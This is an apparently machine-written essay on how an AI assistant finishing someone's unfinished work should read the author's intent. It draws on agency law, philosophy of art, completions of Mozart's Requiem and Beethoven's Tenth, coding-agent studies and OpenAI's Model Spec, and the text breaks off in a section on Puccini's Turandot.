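# Finishing someone else's unfinished work: how an AI assistant should read and follow the author's intent

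## What a finisher has to decide

Finishing someone else's work means supplying the missing parts of a text, program or composition that its author left incomplete. Composers and editors have long done this, often after the author's death. AI assistants, software built on large language models that writes prose and code on request, now do it for living authors whose instructions may be only two words long. The assistant has to work out what the author was trying to make, then decide whether to continue as the author would have, improve on the work, or stop where there is no more evidence of what the author intended.

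The *principal* is the person the assistant works for, here the author of the unfinished work or, if the author has moved on, its current owner. The *fragment* is the part of the work that exists when someone else takes over, along with any notes and sketches. The *finisher* is the person or machine that continues it. People use *completion* to mean either the finished whole or the part the finisher adds.

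### The expense script

Take a half-written program for checking expenses. Its author has written three functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) and left a stub, a function with a name but no working contents:

- `load_expenses` loads the expenses and silently drops any row with no amount.
- `parse_date` handles dates written as day-month-year text.
- `total_by_month` adds up spending by month. Nothing calls it yet.
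- `flag_large(expenses, limit)` is the stub. It holds only the comment "flag large expenses".

The author hands this to an assistant with the instruction "finish this".

"Large" could refer to single items, so that with a limit of 500 the function would pick out a laptop that cost 620, or to monthly totals, so that it would pick out a month in which forty small purchases came to 900. The author may also have dropped the rows with no amount on purpose, since they add nothing to a total. If it was a mistake, real expenses are left out before any check runs.

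### The principal and the evident intent

*Principal* is a term from the law of agency. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that arises when a principal agrees that an agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. AI developers have borrowed the word. In introducing the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, Anthropic applies the term to itself, to the operators who build products on the models, and to end users. An assistant can therefore have several principals at once, though only the author matters for the expense script.

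Agency law also addresses how far a short instruction reaches. The same Restatement, as reprinted in the teaching collection Open Casebook, lets an agent do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, plus whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, "as the agent reasonably understands" them when deciding how to act. The casebook gives the example of a car repair. Someone told to fix the brakes doesn't need separate permission for each turn of the wrench and may order parts if the repair can't happen without them, but doesn't have permission to open a laboratory for new braking technology.

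*Evident intent* is close to this standard. It is what a competent reader can infer from the fragment and its context about what the author was trying to make, which can differ from what the author privately had in mind. Suppose the script's author took "large" to mean anything above the department's average, but left no sign of this in the fragment or its context. The author may well dislike the finished script, but the finisher hasn't misread the fragment.

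### Continuing, transforming, revising

Continuing a work means adding parts it lacks, as when the assistant writes the body of `flag_large`. Transforming it means putting existing content into another form, such as by translating a story, reformatting a report, or moving the script to another programming language. Revising it means changing content that is already there. An assistant that makes `load_expenses` keep the rows with no amount has revised the script, even if it had good reasons to do so.

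These categories overlap in practice. In 1821 Schubert laid out a whole symphony in E major but orchestrated only the slow introduction and the first 110 bars, leaving the rest mostly as a melodic line. Anyone who orchestrates the rest is both continuing the work and transforming it.

In software, continuing someone's work often involves revising it. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes a test in which researchers place a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits a project on its own, in a codebase that already contains a weaker agent's wrong or insufficient fix. The agent can't finish the job without deciding how much of that fix to keep. Changes to existing code are also common. *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits via Interleaving Neural-based Induction and Tool-based Deduction* (2026) cites a figure of over 70% for the share of incremental edits among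 the changes in projects' histories. A request that says only "finish this" clearly permits continuing the work, but it is much less clear how much revising it permits.

### Manner, plan and purpose

A finisher can be faithful to an author in three ways. *Fidelity to manner* means keeping the author's style, conventions and habits. *Fidelity to plan* means keeping the structure and content the author had decided on. *Fidelity to purpose* means making the work do what it was meant to do, even where manner or plan must change.

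Manner is the easiest to observe, and coding agents are good at picking it up. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to add a feature to a small web program. The tests covered details for which two solutions work equally well, such as sending an identifier as a number or as text. With no examples in the code, the agents almost always made the same choice. When all the existing code did the opposite, they followed the code in 359 of 360 runs. The task description had told them to follow existing conventions, so the result is stronger evidence that they can detect a convention than that they would follow one unprompted.

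A finisher can copy a convention without knowing the reason for it. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a programmer may have written a long chain of if-else conditions because of an earlier requirement or just out of preference, and the code looks the same either way. A chain written to meet a requirement belongs to the plan, while one written out of preference belongs to the manner. Stating the intended convention in writing helps. When the researchers added a rule that contradicted the existing code and stated that the rule took precedence, the agents produced working code that obeyed it in 59 of 60 runs, compared with 38 of 60 when they had only a code example of the new style.

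"Finish this" contains no such statement, and in the expense script the three fidelities soon conflict. The existing code handles awkward data only by skipping it without comment. A finisher faithful to that manner would write a `flag_large` that silently skips anything odd. If the purpose is to catch spending that somebody ought to look at, this would serve it poorly, because an expense with no amount may be something a checker wants to see.

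The author's plan can also conflict with its purpose. The stub has a single `limit`. Suppose the script will run for an office whose rent exceeds that limit every month. The function will flag the rent every time, and people will stop reading the flags. Separate limits for different kinds of expense would serve the purpose better, but the finisher would have to change the author's design. The stub is only weak evidence that the author had firmly decided on a single limit.

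### What makes a work unfinished

Philosophers of art have written about whether an author was done with a work. Trogdon (2024), in *Complete Artworks without Authors*, credits the basic distinction between two kinds of completeness to Livingston's *Counting fragments, and Frenhofer's paradox* (1999). A work is *genetically* complete when the process of making it has reached its proper end, which on most accounts depends on the author having stopped and been satisfied. It is *aesthetically* complete when it has qualities, such as unity, that make it a coherent whole.

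A work can have either kind of completeness without the other. Trogdon and Livingston (2014), in *The Complete Work*, imagine two heaps of old stones that look exactly alike. One is a Romanesque chapel whose builders never finished it, and the other is an eighteenth-century garden ruin, built to look that way. Only the ruin is a finished work, but you couldn't tell that by inspecting the stones. Schubert's "Unfinished" Symphony is the reverse case, because its two completed movements satisfy listeners, but that doesn't show that Schubert was finished with it.

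Philosophers disagree about what makes a work genetically complete. *Philosophy of Digital Art as Collaboration* (Corsa, 2019) describes Livingston's earlier view that a work is complete only if its maker freely decides that it is. But makers can change their minds or be unsure. Géricault decided that *The Raft of the Medusa* was done and sent it off to be exhibited, then made significant changes. Picasso apparently said he didn't know whether *Guernica* was finished, and let it go to the World's Fair anyway. Trogdon and Livingston therefore replace the decision with a disposition. On their view, a work is complete once its author is settled, for the right sort of reason, against making significant changes, even when someone suggests one. An author who gives up in despair or stops under threat doesn't meet this condition, but one who is still willing to fix typos can.

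Darren Hudson Hick looks at public acts instead. On his account, which Corsa quotes, a work is complete if the artist willingly publishes it and doesn't declare it unfinished. A third approach, which Trogdon adapts from Guy Rohrbaugh, counts a work as complete when it satisfies the artist's plan for it. Orson Welles never settled on a plan for his film of *Don Quixote*. He worked on it on and off for decades and kept changing his mind about what sort of film it should be, so a finisher would have to supply much of the plan as well as the missing scenes.

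Hick's test is the easiest for a finisher to apply, because a stub with a comment in it shows that work is unfinished as clearly as a notice reading "draft" does. The plan account is better for identifying what is missing. On Trogdon and Livingston's account, the author decides whether the work is finished, so writing `flag_large` doesn't by itself finish the expense script, because the author may look at the result and want something significant changed.

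The finisher also doesn't need to give one verdict on the whole script. In *How to Understand the Completion of Art*, Grafton-Cardwell (2020) complains that philosophers have noticed that a work can be complete in one way and not in another, but have gone on arguing as if this hardly mattered. It matters here because the author may or may not have been done with `load_expenses`. If they were, dropping the rows was a settled choice, and changing that would override it. If they meant to come back to the function, it is part of the unfinished work.

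### Authors who can answer and authors who can't

The best-known completions involve dead authors. Edward Elgar left fragments of a third symphony, and the composer Anthony Payne later made a complete work from them. Trogdon and Livingston argue that the two men did not collaborate, because collaborators must recognise each other's plans as part of a common project, and Elgar never thought he shared one with Payne. On their view, Elgar's symphony is still incomplete, and Payne made a new work derived from Elgar's.

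An author who types "finish this" and reads the result can still share a plan with the assistant and correct it along the way. Similarly, in law, an ongoing agency requires a principal who still exists and can give further instructions.

Posthumous completions of music and literature are a limited guide for assistants. They are good evidence of how much a skilled reader can recover from sketches, but they can't show when a finisher should have asked the author, who was dead and can't settle disputes about the result. In 1935 Alfredo Casella completed two of Muzio Clementi's late symphonies and judged that too little survived of two others. Forty years later Pietro Spada completed those as well, and we can't know which of them read Clementi better.

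Living authors can also refuse to finish a work. Times Higher Education's review of *Art and Authority*, a book by the philosopher K. E. Gover, describes how a museum spent several months and $300,000 gathering materials for an installation by the artist Christoph Büchel, but couldn't obtain the Boeing 727 fuselage he insisted on. Büchel declared the work unfinished and would neither complete it nor take it away.

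Some assistants do face something like Payne's situation. When a programmer has left the company, the program's current owner can say what it should do now, but may not know what the programmer meant by "large".

### How assistants meet fragments

Editing software used to complete only the word a person had begun to type. *The Era of Tab Continuation* (Pike, 2025) describes the newer habit of pressing the tab key to accept a whole next step. In one example outside code, someone renames a spreadsheet column from "Average" to "Total", and the program offers to change the formula below to match. *Next Edit Prediction* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) defines the general task as predicting where the next edit will go and what it will be, based on recent edits and without any instruction. On its 210 test cases, Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, found the right place 80% of the time and reproduced the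 actual edit 47% of the time. The second measure is somewhat strict, because a different edit may work just as well; a second model, acting as judge, accepted 65%. At Ant Group, over 20,000 developers use the tool described in *NES* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025), and they accepted about 43% of its suggested edits in daily work.

Builders of these tools have had trouble deciding how readily the tools should suggest edits. GitHub first trained its model on pull requests, the polished changes that programmers submit for review, and the model tended to leave unfinished code alone. Pull requests show the finished change but not the abandoned attempts that preceded it. Training on recordings of people editing worked better. A later version, which could suggest edits anywhere in a file, did so too readily. Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds (2026), in *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions*,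 trace this to training data with too few cases in which the right move was to stay put. Some developers told GitHub that the tool interrupted too much, while others wanted it to suggest edits more readily.

Agents now take on whole projects, which gives them much more to read and many more ways to go wrong. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) treats the developer's intent as a hidden state, because the agent can observe files and test results but must infer the reasons behind the design from earlier changes, code reviews and discussion threads. Agents often miss project conventions, and according to work cited in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), people still have to revise the agents' contributions substantially as a result. Developers have responded by writing their conventions in files such as AGENTS.md, which the agent reads in every session. In four open-source projects, Zhu and colleagues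 found that one rule in such a file raised the number of runs that both worked and followed the wanted convention from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120.

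## The case for finishing the work as its author would have

An assistant that has read the fragment still needs a rule for filling the gaps. The simplest is to write what the author would have written. Under the comment "flag large expenses", for example, the assistant writes the check it thinks this author would have written, even if a different check would catch more wasteful spending.

### Ownership, the request and trust

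The work belongs to its author, who chose the problem, made the decisions already in the fragment, and will have to live with the result. If a colleague asks why the script flagged her laptop, the author has to answer. Their authority over the work doesn't depend on their skill. People are entitled to write mediocre novels and clumsy programs, and helping them finish one doesn't give anyone the right to turn it into something else.

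By asking the assistant to finish the fragment, the author has also told it that they want to keep what they wrote. If they had wanted a new expense checker, they could have asked for one in a sentence, without first writing three functions.

An assistant that finishes work as the author would have is also easier to trust. Suppose one assistant writes what the author would have written nine times out of ten, while another produces something cleverer half the time and something unwanted the other half. The author can check the first assistant's work quickly, because it looks like their own, but has to read every line of the second's. They will sensibly give the first one longer tasks and more freedom. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, uses similar reasoning. It sets out default behaviours because a model that worked everything out from general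 principles on the spot would be harder for people to predict.

The argument from trust is weaker on its own than it seems, because an assistant that rewrote everything in its own house style would also be predictable once people had learned the style. The advantage of following the author's intent is that the author doesn't have to learn anything, since they already know roughly what they would have done.

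### Which intentions count

Philosophers of literature have long argued about how an author's intentions affect a work's meaning, and two of their answers are useful here. *Actual intentionalism* holds that the author's actual intentions help determine the correct interpretation. Noël Carroll defends a modest version in *Art, Intention, and Conversation* (1992), in which an intention counts only if the finished text can support it, so an author can't make "cat" mean "dog" just by intending it. Carroll compares reading to conversation, in which we normally want to know what the other person meant and would feel we had missed something if we settled for a cleverer reading of their words.

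Carroll discusses Ed Wood's low-budget science-fiction film *Plan 9 from Outer Space*, whose continuity errors some critics had praised as a subversion of Hollywood style. He objects that Wood was trying to make an ordinary film and failing. The dropped rows in `load_expenses` raise the same problem, because they look identical whether the author dropped them on purpose or by mistake.

*Hypothetical intentionalism*, as Jerrold Levinson presents it in *Intention and Interpretation in Literature* (1996), holds that a work means what a suitably informed reader would most reasonably take its author to have intended, even if the author actually intended something else. The reader relies on the text, its genre, the author's other works and what is publicly known about the author. Diaries and private declarations of meaning don't count, because Levinson sees literature as a public practice in which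 an author who publishes accepts that the text must convey the meaning. He does count the author's actual intentions about what kind of thing the work is, such as whether it is a poem or a set of notes.

Carroll replies that the best hypothesis is ordinarily just how we find out what someone meant. If a letter turns up that proves the hypothesis wrong, it would be odd to keep the hypothesis.

Suppose the author of the expense script once wrote to a friend, "by large I mean the monthly totals". Carroll would let the message settle the matter, because the code can support that reading. Levinson would exclude such private evidence if the script were a published poem, because a published poem's author has released it to the public. The author of a fragment hasn't done that, so Carroll's view of evidence suits unfinished work better, and a finisher should use the letters, sketches and chat messages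 they have legitimately been given. Levinson's account still describes well how the finisher uses that evidence, by forming the best hypothesis a competent reader could form. The evident intent, as defined earlier, combines Carroll's view of what counts as evidence with Levinson's account of how to interpret it.

Both philosophers' theories concern intentions about an existing text, not about how to finish one. Whoever wrote `flag_large` may never have thought about an expense of exactly 500 when the limit is 500, and then there is no actual intention to discover. The finisher has to estimate what the author *would have* decided, and perhaps nobody, including the author, can say whether the estimate is right.

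### Mozart's Requiem

Several people have tried to finish Mozart's Requiem as he would have. Count Franz von Walsegg, who probably meant to pass the piece off as his own, commissioned it anonymously in 1791 and paid half the fee in advance. Mozart died on 5 December that year with the score incomplete, and his widow Constanze needed a finished score to collect the rest of the fee. The first people to work on completing it were therefore working for Constanze, not Mozart, and she needed a score that would pass as entirely Mozart's.

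In Mozart's manuscript only the opening Introit is complete in every part. For the Kyrie, most of the Sequence (the long setting of the *Dies irae* poem) and the Offertory, he wrote out the voices, the bass line and a few important instrumental lines, such as the trombone solo in the Tuba mirum and the first violins in the Confutatis. Most of what these movements lack is accompaniment and inner harmony. The Lacrimosa, which ends the Sequence, breaks off after eight bars. The manuscript has nothing for the Sanctus, Benedictus, Agnus Dei or Communion. At the end of the Offertory Mozart wrote "Quam olim da capo", which may be the last words he wrote. This is an instruction to repeat an earlier fugue, so a finisher doesn't have to guess what goes there.

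Constanze turned first to Joseph Eybler, who wrote his orchestration directly into Mozart's manuscript as far as the Lacrimosa, added two bars to that movement, and gave the score back. Franz Xaver Süssmayr then took over. He made his own orchestration from the Kyrie onwards, finished the Lacrimosa, composed a Sanctus, Benedictus and Agnus Dei, and set the Communion's words to the music of the Introit and Kyrie. He and Constanze both said Mozart had asked for this reuse. Süssmayr also imitated Mozart's musical handwriting, and the score the count received had a forged Mozart signature dated 1792, after Mozart's death.

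Süssmayr's version became the standard one, but musicians have complained about it ever since. Since the 1960s many have made their own versions. Franz Beyer, Richard Maunder and Robert Levin each intervened to a different degree.

| Part | Mozart's manuscript | Süssmayr (1792) | Beyer (1970s) | Maunder (1988) | Levin (1991) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introit | Complete | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
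| Kyrie to Confutatis; Offertory | Voices, bass line, some instrumental lines | Orchestrated | Revised Süssmayr's orchestration | Made a new orchestration | Adjusted Süssmayr's orchestration |
| Lacrimosa | Eight bars | Finished, with a two-chord "Amen" | Kept with revisions | Recomposed from bar 9 | Revised to lead into a fugue |
| "Amen" fugue | Sketch on a separate sheet | Absent | Absent | Completed | Completed |
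| Sanctus and Benedictus | Nothing | Composed | Kept with small repairs | Removed | Kept, with a longer "Hosanna" fugue |
| Agnus Dei | Nothing | Composed | Kept | Kept | Kept with adjustments |
| Communion | Nothing | Reused the Introit and Kyrie | Kept | Kept | Kept |

All of them claimed to be serving Mozart. Beyer wanted to bring the orchestration closer to Mozart's style while leaving Süssmayr's structure alone. Maunder went back to the manuscript and modelled his orchestration on passages in Mozart's late operas. Levin corrected details throughout and lengthened the "Hosanna" on the model of the Mass in C minor. But he said in an interview that he had changed the traditional version as little as possible, out of respect for its centuries of use, so he was trying to be faithful to the Requiem audiences knew as well as to Mozart. Howard Arman, who published a version in 2020, left Süssmayr's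 last movements alone because he thought that editors who alter them depart from Süssmayr's intentions without getting any closer to Mozart's.

Much of the disagreement is about what Süssmayr knew. Constanze wrote of "a few scraps of paper with music on them" found on Mozart's desk, and if Süssmayr had those, the movements he composed might contain Mozart's ideas. But Süssmayr claimed the Sanctus, Benedictus and Agnus Dei as his own. Neither account is fully reliable, since she was selling a work by Mozart and he stood to gain credit as a composer.

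The music doesn't settle who wrote the Agnus Dei. The movement resembles a passage in one of Mozart's early masses, K. 220, and its choral bass quotes the theme of the Introit. Maunder, who had pointed out the first resemblance, kept the movement but rejected the Sanctus and Benedictus. But a pupil trying to sound like Mozart might well borrow from an old Mozart mass, so the resemblance is consistent with either man having written it. Many arguments about the Requiem also assume that the good passages must be Mozart's and the clumsy ones Süssmayr's. That assumption is circular as a way to find out who wrote what, and it is a bad habit for anyone finishing another person's work. Someone who assumes that every flaw in a program came from a previous helper will "restore" a design that the author never had.

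The case for the "Amen" fugue is better. In the 1960s a scholar found a sketch for it on a sheet that also contains sketches for the Rex tremendae, another movement of the Requiem, and for the overture to *The Magic Flute*, which dates the sheet to late 1791. The fugue's subject is the Requiem's main theme turned upside down. The Requiem is also Mozart's only work from those months that contains the word "Amen". Levin adds that a fugue here would complete a pattern in which each large section ends with one. H. C. Robbins Landon nevertheless thought the sketch might belong to a separate, unfinished mass in D minor.

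Landon's alternative seems less likely, since many independent signs point to the Requiem. Even so, a sketch shows only that Mozart considered an idea, and he may have dropped it later. Süssmayr left the fugue out, perhaps because he never saw the sketch, couldn't finish it, or knew Mozart had given it up.

Despite all this, the finishers agree about a great deal. None of these three rewrote the Introit or discarded the vocal lines Mozart left for the Kyrie, Sequence and Offertory. Their versions differ most where Mozart left the least material. An instruction to write what the author would have written therefore works well for the missing viola part but poorly for the missing Sanctus, where the finisher chooses what the movement will be and presents that choice as an inference.

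### Beethoven's Tenth and the probable continuation

Levin also joined the best-known attempt to do this kind of work by machine. Beethoven died in 1827, leaving only scattered sketches for a tenth symphony. In 1988 the musicologist Barry Cooper assembled a first movement from about 250 bars of those sketches. In 2019 a group that included the composer Walter Werzowa, the computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal and Levin set out to produce two more movements, a scherzo and a finale, with support from Deutsche Telekom. An orchestra in Bonn gave the first performance in October 2021.

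Elgammal described the method in *How a Team of Musicologists and Computer Scientists Completed Beethoven's Unfinished 10th Symphony* (2021). The musicologists first worked out which sketches might belong to which movement. The team trained its system on Beethoven's music, then broke composition into smaller tasks:

- developing a short phrase into a longer passage in a given form, such as a scherzo or a fugue;
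- adding harmony to a melody;
- joining two sections with a bridge;
- writing a coda;
- distributing the music among the instruments.

The system offered alternative continuations, and the human experts chose which to feed back into it for the next round. Elgammal acknowledged that the team had no machine that could turn sketches into a symphony at the push of a button.

This selection makes it hard to tell whose judgment the result reflects. The experts presumably chose passages that sounded right to them, which improves the style but isn't evidence of what Beethoven planned. Cooper, who heard an early extract in 2019, said it was not remotely convincing as a reconstruction of what Beethoven intended, though he thought further work might improve it.

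The deeper objection is that a continuation can be probable without being what the composer intended. A system trained to predict notes estimates what usually comes next in similar music, whereas Beethoven would have made one choice, possibly an unusual one. A system trained on his first eight symphonies would have given very little probability to a choir entering in the last movement of the ninth.

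Small uncertainties also compound. If a finisher has a 90% chance of matching the author on each of twenty independent choices, the chance of matching on all twenty is about 12%. Each choice can seem plausible even when the author would never have written the finished whole.

The objection applies to assistants too. Perhaps most programmers who write "flag large expenses" mean single items, which makes that reading more probable before anyone looks at the rest of the file. To follow this author's intent, the assistant has to look for signs that this author differs from most programmers. Human experts also extrapolate, but Levin based his argument about the "Amen" on a design he found in the work itself, which brings it closer to Mozart's plan than a count of how often Mozart wrote fugues would. The 2021 system couldn't argue from a plan in this way. Today's assistants can at least try, because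 they can read an author's notes and give reasons for a choice.

In a later case, software cleaned up a recording but did not choose any of the notes. The Beatles' "Now and Then" (2023) began as a home recording John Lennon made in the late 1970s. His former bandmates gave up on it in 1995, partly because the piano obscured his voice. Machine-learning software later separated the two, and Paul McCartney and Ringo Starr finished the song using guitar parts George Harrison had recorded before his death. Their knowledge of Lennon was a better guide to his intentions than any model's output would have been, yet they still left out a passage he had sung on the tape.

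### What AI developers ask of their models

OpenAI has written parts of this position into its Model Spec. Under the rule on the letter and spirit of instructions in the 27 October 2025 version, the assistant should consider both the literal wording of instructions and "the underlying intent and context in which they were given". OpenAI applies this even when the user gives no instruction, as when someone pastes in an error message and hopes for an explanation. A request to "finish this" gives the assistant only slightly more information about what the user wants.

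The same rule also forbids the assistant to pursue goals in ways that "aren't directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". In OpenAI's example, a user has a difficult relationship with a colleague. The assistant may suggest how to approach the colleague but may not write to them on its own initiative. Similarly, realising that the author of the expense script wants to reduce waste doesn't entitle an assistant to email the people whose purchases it has flagged.

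A separate rule in the October 2025 version requires an agreed *scope of autonomy* for longer tasks. The scope defines which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what side effects are acceptable (money spent, time taken, data used), and when the assistant must stop and check. A product's design can set the scope, as in a coding tool with understood limits on which code it may change. The user and the assistant can also negotiate it, much as a consulting firm submits a description of the work before starting. OpenAI warns against making the scope so narrow that people get used to approving everything automatically.

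Once the scope is agreed, the assistant must keep to it even when going outside it would seem to serve the user better. The 2025 text adds, "No exceptions apply". If a wider scope would produce a much better result, the assistant should tell the user and ask for it. For example, an assistant with permission to write `flag_large` would have to ask before giving the function separate limits for rent and travel if that meant changing other parts of the program.

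OpenAI published a reorganised version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It keeps the substance of the rule about letter and spirit, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomes a longer discussion of that rule. The new version also forbids the model to get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or doing it indirectly. The rules about which instructions take priority now sit under the heading "Be faithful to human intent", according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new version with the August 2026 one.

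The rule on side effects, which in 2025 supplemented the scope of autonomy, has changed more. In October 2025 it was a *root* rule, which no user or developer could override. In the new version it is a *user* rule, which a user can set aside by explicit instruction, although one part remains at root level. The model must still treat side effects as real, even in what looks like a test, "unless explicitly instructed otherwise", a phrase that appears in both the 2025 and the 2026 text. 日本時事新聞 reports that, by default, the model now needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user more than the request would naturally imply. Mowshowitz regrets the demotion, but it fits the argument from ownership, because an author who writes "change whatever you like" has decided how much protection their work needs. The scope rules described above date from October 2025 and may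 not be the current wording, since OpenAI has revised the document at least twice since then.

Under the new material, the model should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations but keep what users said apart from what it inferred about them. In the expense script, the author wrote "flag large expenses". If the assistant takes "large" to mean single items, that is its own inference, and a careful finisher won't later treat it as the author's decision. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also dropped most of its own instructions about style, and that style should now adapt to what people prefer. That removes one source of pressure on a model to replace the author's style with a house style.

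These statements describe what OpenAI wants. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) notes the company's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" them. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the announcement of the October 2026 version, OpenAI also asks for good judgment where instructions don't cover a case, combined with faithfulness to human intent and oversight.

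In its January 2026 announcement of Claude's constitution, Anthropic puts more weight on judgment. It prefers to explain its reasons to the model because a model that follows fixed rules mechanically can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. But it grants that rules make a model's behaviour "more predictable, transparent, and testable".

### An author who would have changed their mind

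Authors rarely carry out a plan unchanged. In 1823 Beethoven sketched a purely instrumental finale for his Ninth Symphony, then wrote the choral one and used the instrumental theme in a string quartet (op. 132). Someone finishing the symphony from that sketch would have had good evidence of Beethoven's plan, but might have left out the "Ode to Joy".

This objection is serious because it relies on the position's own standard, that a finisher should write what the author would have written. A finisher who keeps to a plan the author would have abandoned halfway through fails by that standard. The author of the expense script would probably have run it, seen the rent flagged every month, and given up on the single limit.

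The defender can reply that the author has to be the one to change their mind. Until they do, the finisher has only a recorded decision and a prediction, and the prediction has to be right about both whether the author would have changed course and which course they would have taken. The rent might have led this author to add a second limit, exclude rent altogether, or ignore one flag a month. The 2026 Model Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, similarly allows the model to raise considerations that could lead users to reconsider, but not to treat its prediction of where they will end up as "a decision the user has already made".

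If the author is alive, mistakes are also easier to fix when the finisher has kept to the plan. An author who turns out to want two limits instead of the single one can change a design they already understand, whereas if the finisher wrongly guesses at a new design, the author has to understand it before they can undo it.

A recorded decision is good evidence of what the author wants, but the author can still overrule it. In one of OpenAI's new examples, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model either simply goes ahead or flatly refuses. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception.

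The defender should also concede that the way an author revises is evidence of what they would have written. If earlier versions of the script showed the author replacing single settings with separate ones in other places, a finisher who gave `flag_large` separate limits would be following the author's habits rather than imposing a new idea. Crossed-out bars in a manuscript can also show how a composer revises.

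The reply is weakest when the author can't answer. Mozart could not reconsider the "Amen", so the advice to wait for his decision was no use to Maunder or Levin, who had to include the fugue or leave it out. The owner of an orphaned program is better off, because they have the authority to change the single limit themselves.

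## The case for improving on what the author left

If a finisher keeps the author's single limit in `flag_large`, the script will flag the rent every month, and people will soon ignore its warnings. The author presumably wanted a useful expense checker and asked for help because they hadn't managed to write one alone. This suggests that a finisher should aim for the best version of what the author was trying to make, even if the author would have written something worse.

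### Limits that look like choices

Unfinished work reflects what its author could do as well as what they wanted. A `parse_date` function may handle only one format because the author's office uses no other, or because the author didn't know how to handle a second. An assistant that treats every feature as a deliberate choice will preserve some of the author's limitations as if they were requirements, even though those limitations may be why the author wanted help.

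Faithful continuation also gives the least help to beginners, who need it most. An assistant that continues code in the manner it was written will produce good code for an expert, whose habits are good, but will give a beginner more beginner's code. Most people who hand a half-finished job to a more skilled colleague expect to benefit from that skill, and would be puzzled if the colleague imitated their weaknesses.

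A sensible defender of improvement would respect what the author has plainly decided. If the comment in the stub had read "one limit only, accounts department insists", that would settle the matter. The defender claims only that silence and clumsiness aren't decisions, so the finisher may do their best work there. That is closer to what lawyers call a best-interests standard than to substituted judgment, which means choosing what the person would have chosen.

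Records of how people use assistants give this some support. *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild* (Mysore, Das and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 250,000 writing sessions from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and 68,000 from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. After seeing a draft, people often restated or expanded their request, asked questions about the text, or changed its style or content. One user asked for a document reviewing an intern's three months at City Hall, then asked what else could go under areas for improvement. People writing professional and technical documents tended to ask questions like this, apparently to learn what such a document should contain, so they couldn't have specified it in their first request.

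But the sample leaves out everyone who took the first draft and left. And when someone restates a request, their intention may have been fixed all along, and the assistant may have misread it.

### The intentional fallacy

In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), the critic W. K. Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley argued that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a literary work. A poem shows what the poet intended if the poet succeeded, but it is poor evidence if the poet failed, and a critic then has to look for the intention in letters and memoirs. They also argued that critics shouldn't want intention as a standard, because a published poem belongs to the public. They compared judging a poem to judging a pudding or a machine, since we ask only that it work.

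The expense script actually is a machine, so this part of the argument carries over well. If the script flags the rent every month, the author's intention doesn't make it a better script. But the script's purpose is less obvious than a pudding's. Whether it works depends on whether the office wants to catch extravagant purchases or months of overspending, and the finisher can only learn that from the author or the office.

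The claim that intentions are unavailable applies poorly here, because a living client can often explain theirs within seconds. Wimsatt and Beardsley also make an exception for practical messages, which succeed only if the reader correctly infers what the sender meant. "Finish this" is a practical message, so even by their account, the assistant should read the request according to the author's intention, although that intention doesn't determine how good the resulting script is.

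Their remarks on revision are awkward for anyone who wants to improve a fragment. They say an author who revises may get closer to the original intention, but only in the very abstract sense that the author meant to write a better work and now has. The concrete intention behind the first draft must have been different. They quote a constable in a Thomas Hardy story, who explains that "the man we were in search of was not the man we wanted".

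Nearly every author wants their program to be good, so a finisher who appeals to that wish could justify almost any change, including throwing the fragment away and starting again. The argument for improvement needs the narrower aim of making a better version of what this particular author was making. The finisher then has to read the fragment as carefully as someone who meant to continue it faithfully.

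### Finishing *The Wheel of Time*

Robert Jordan died in September 2007 before he could write the last book of his fantasy series *The Wheel of Time*. He had once said that his notes would be destroyed if he died first, but in his final months he wrote and dictated what he could so that someone else could finish the series. Harriet McDougal, his widow and editor, chose the novelist Brandon Sanderson. Jordan left about two hundred pages of scenes, outlines and notes for the last book, including an ending he had drafted. Sanderson turned the planned single volume into three, published between 2009 and 2013.

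In his foreword to the first of them, *The Gathering Storm*, Sanderson says he didn't try to imitate Jordan's style. He adapted his own to suit the series and concentrated on staying true to the characters. He compares himself to a new director who takes over some scenes of a film but keeps the same actors and script.

Writing in his own style let Sanderson use the skills he had, while an imitation of Jordan that fell slightly short would have distracted readers on every page. Many readers had complained that Jordan's later volumes were slow, and Sanderson's moved faster.

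Still, manner turned out to be hard to separate from the rest. Sanderson has since said that he got Mat Cauthon, one of the main characters, wrong in his first volume. He tried too hard to make Mat funny, when much of Jordan's humour had come from the gap between how Mat saw himself and what he did. A reader who loved Mat would have counted his voice as part of the story.

The books also support the case for improvement less than they first appear to. Jordan wanted somebody to finish the series, and he had written the ending. McDougal edited all three volumes and could reject anything she thought wrong. Sanderson had to decide a great deal, since by his account some notes listed two incompatible possibilities, but McDougal, who owned the work, read every draft.

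### Two endings for *Turandot*

Giacomo Puccini died in November 1924 with his opera *Turandot* unfinished. He had completed the score up to the death of Liù, an enslaved woman who kills herself to protect Prince Calaf. He still had to write the duet in which Calaf wins over the cruel princess Turandot, and the triumphant close. He was ill, but he had also struggled with the duet for years and kept asking his librettists to rewrite it. The audience has just watched Liù die for Calaf, and must now rejoice as he marries the woman responsible. The ending was missing partly because Puccini hadn't solved this problem. He left 23 sheets of sketches, including the note "poi Tristano" ("then Tristan"), presumably a reference to Wagner's *Tristan und Isolde*.

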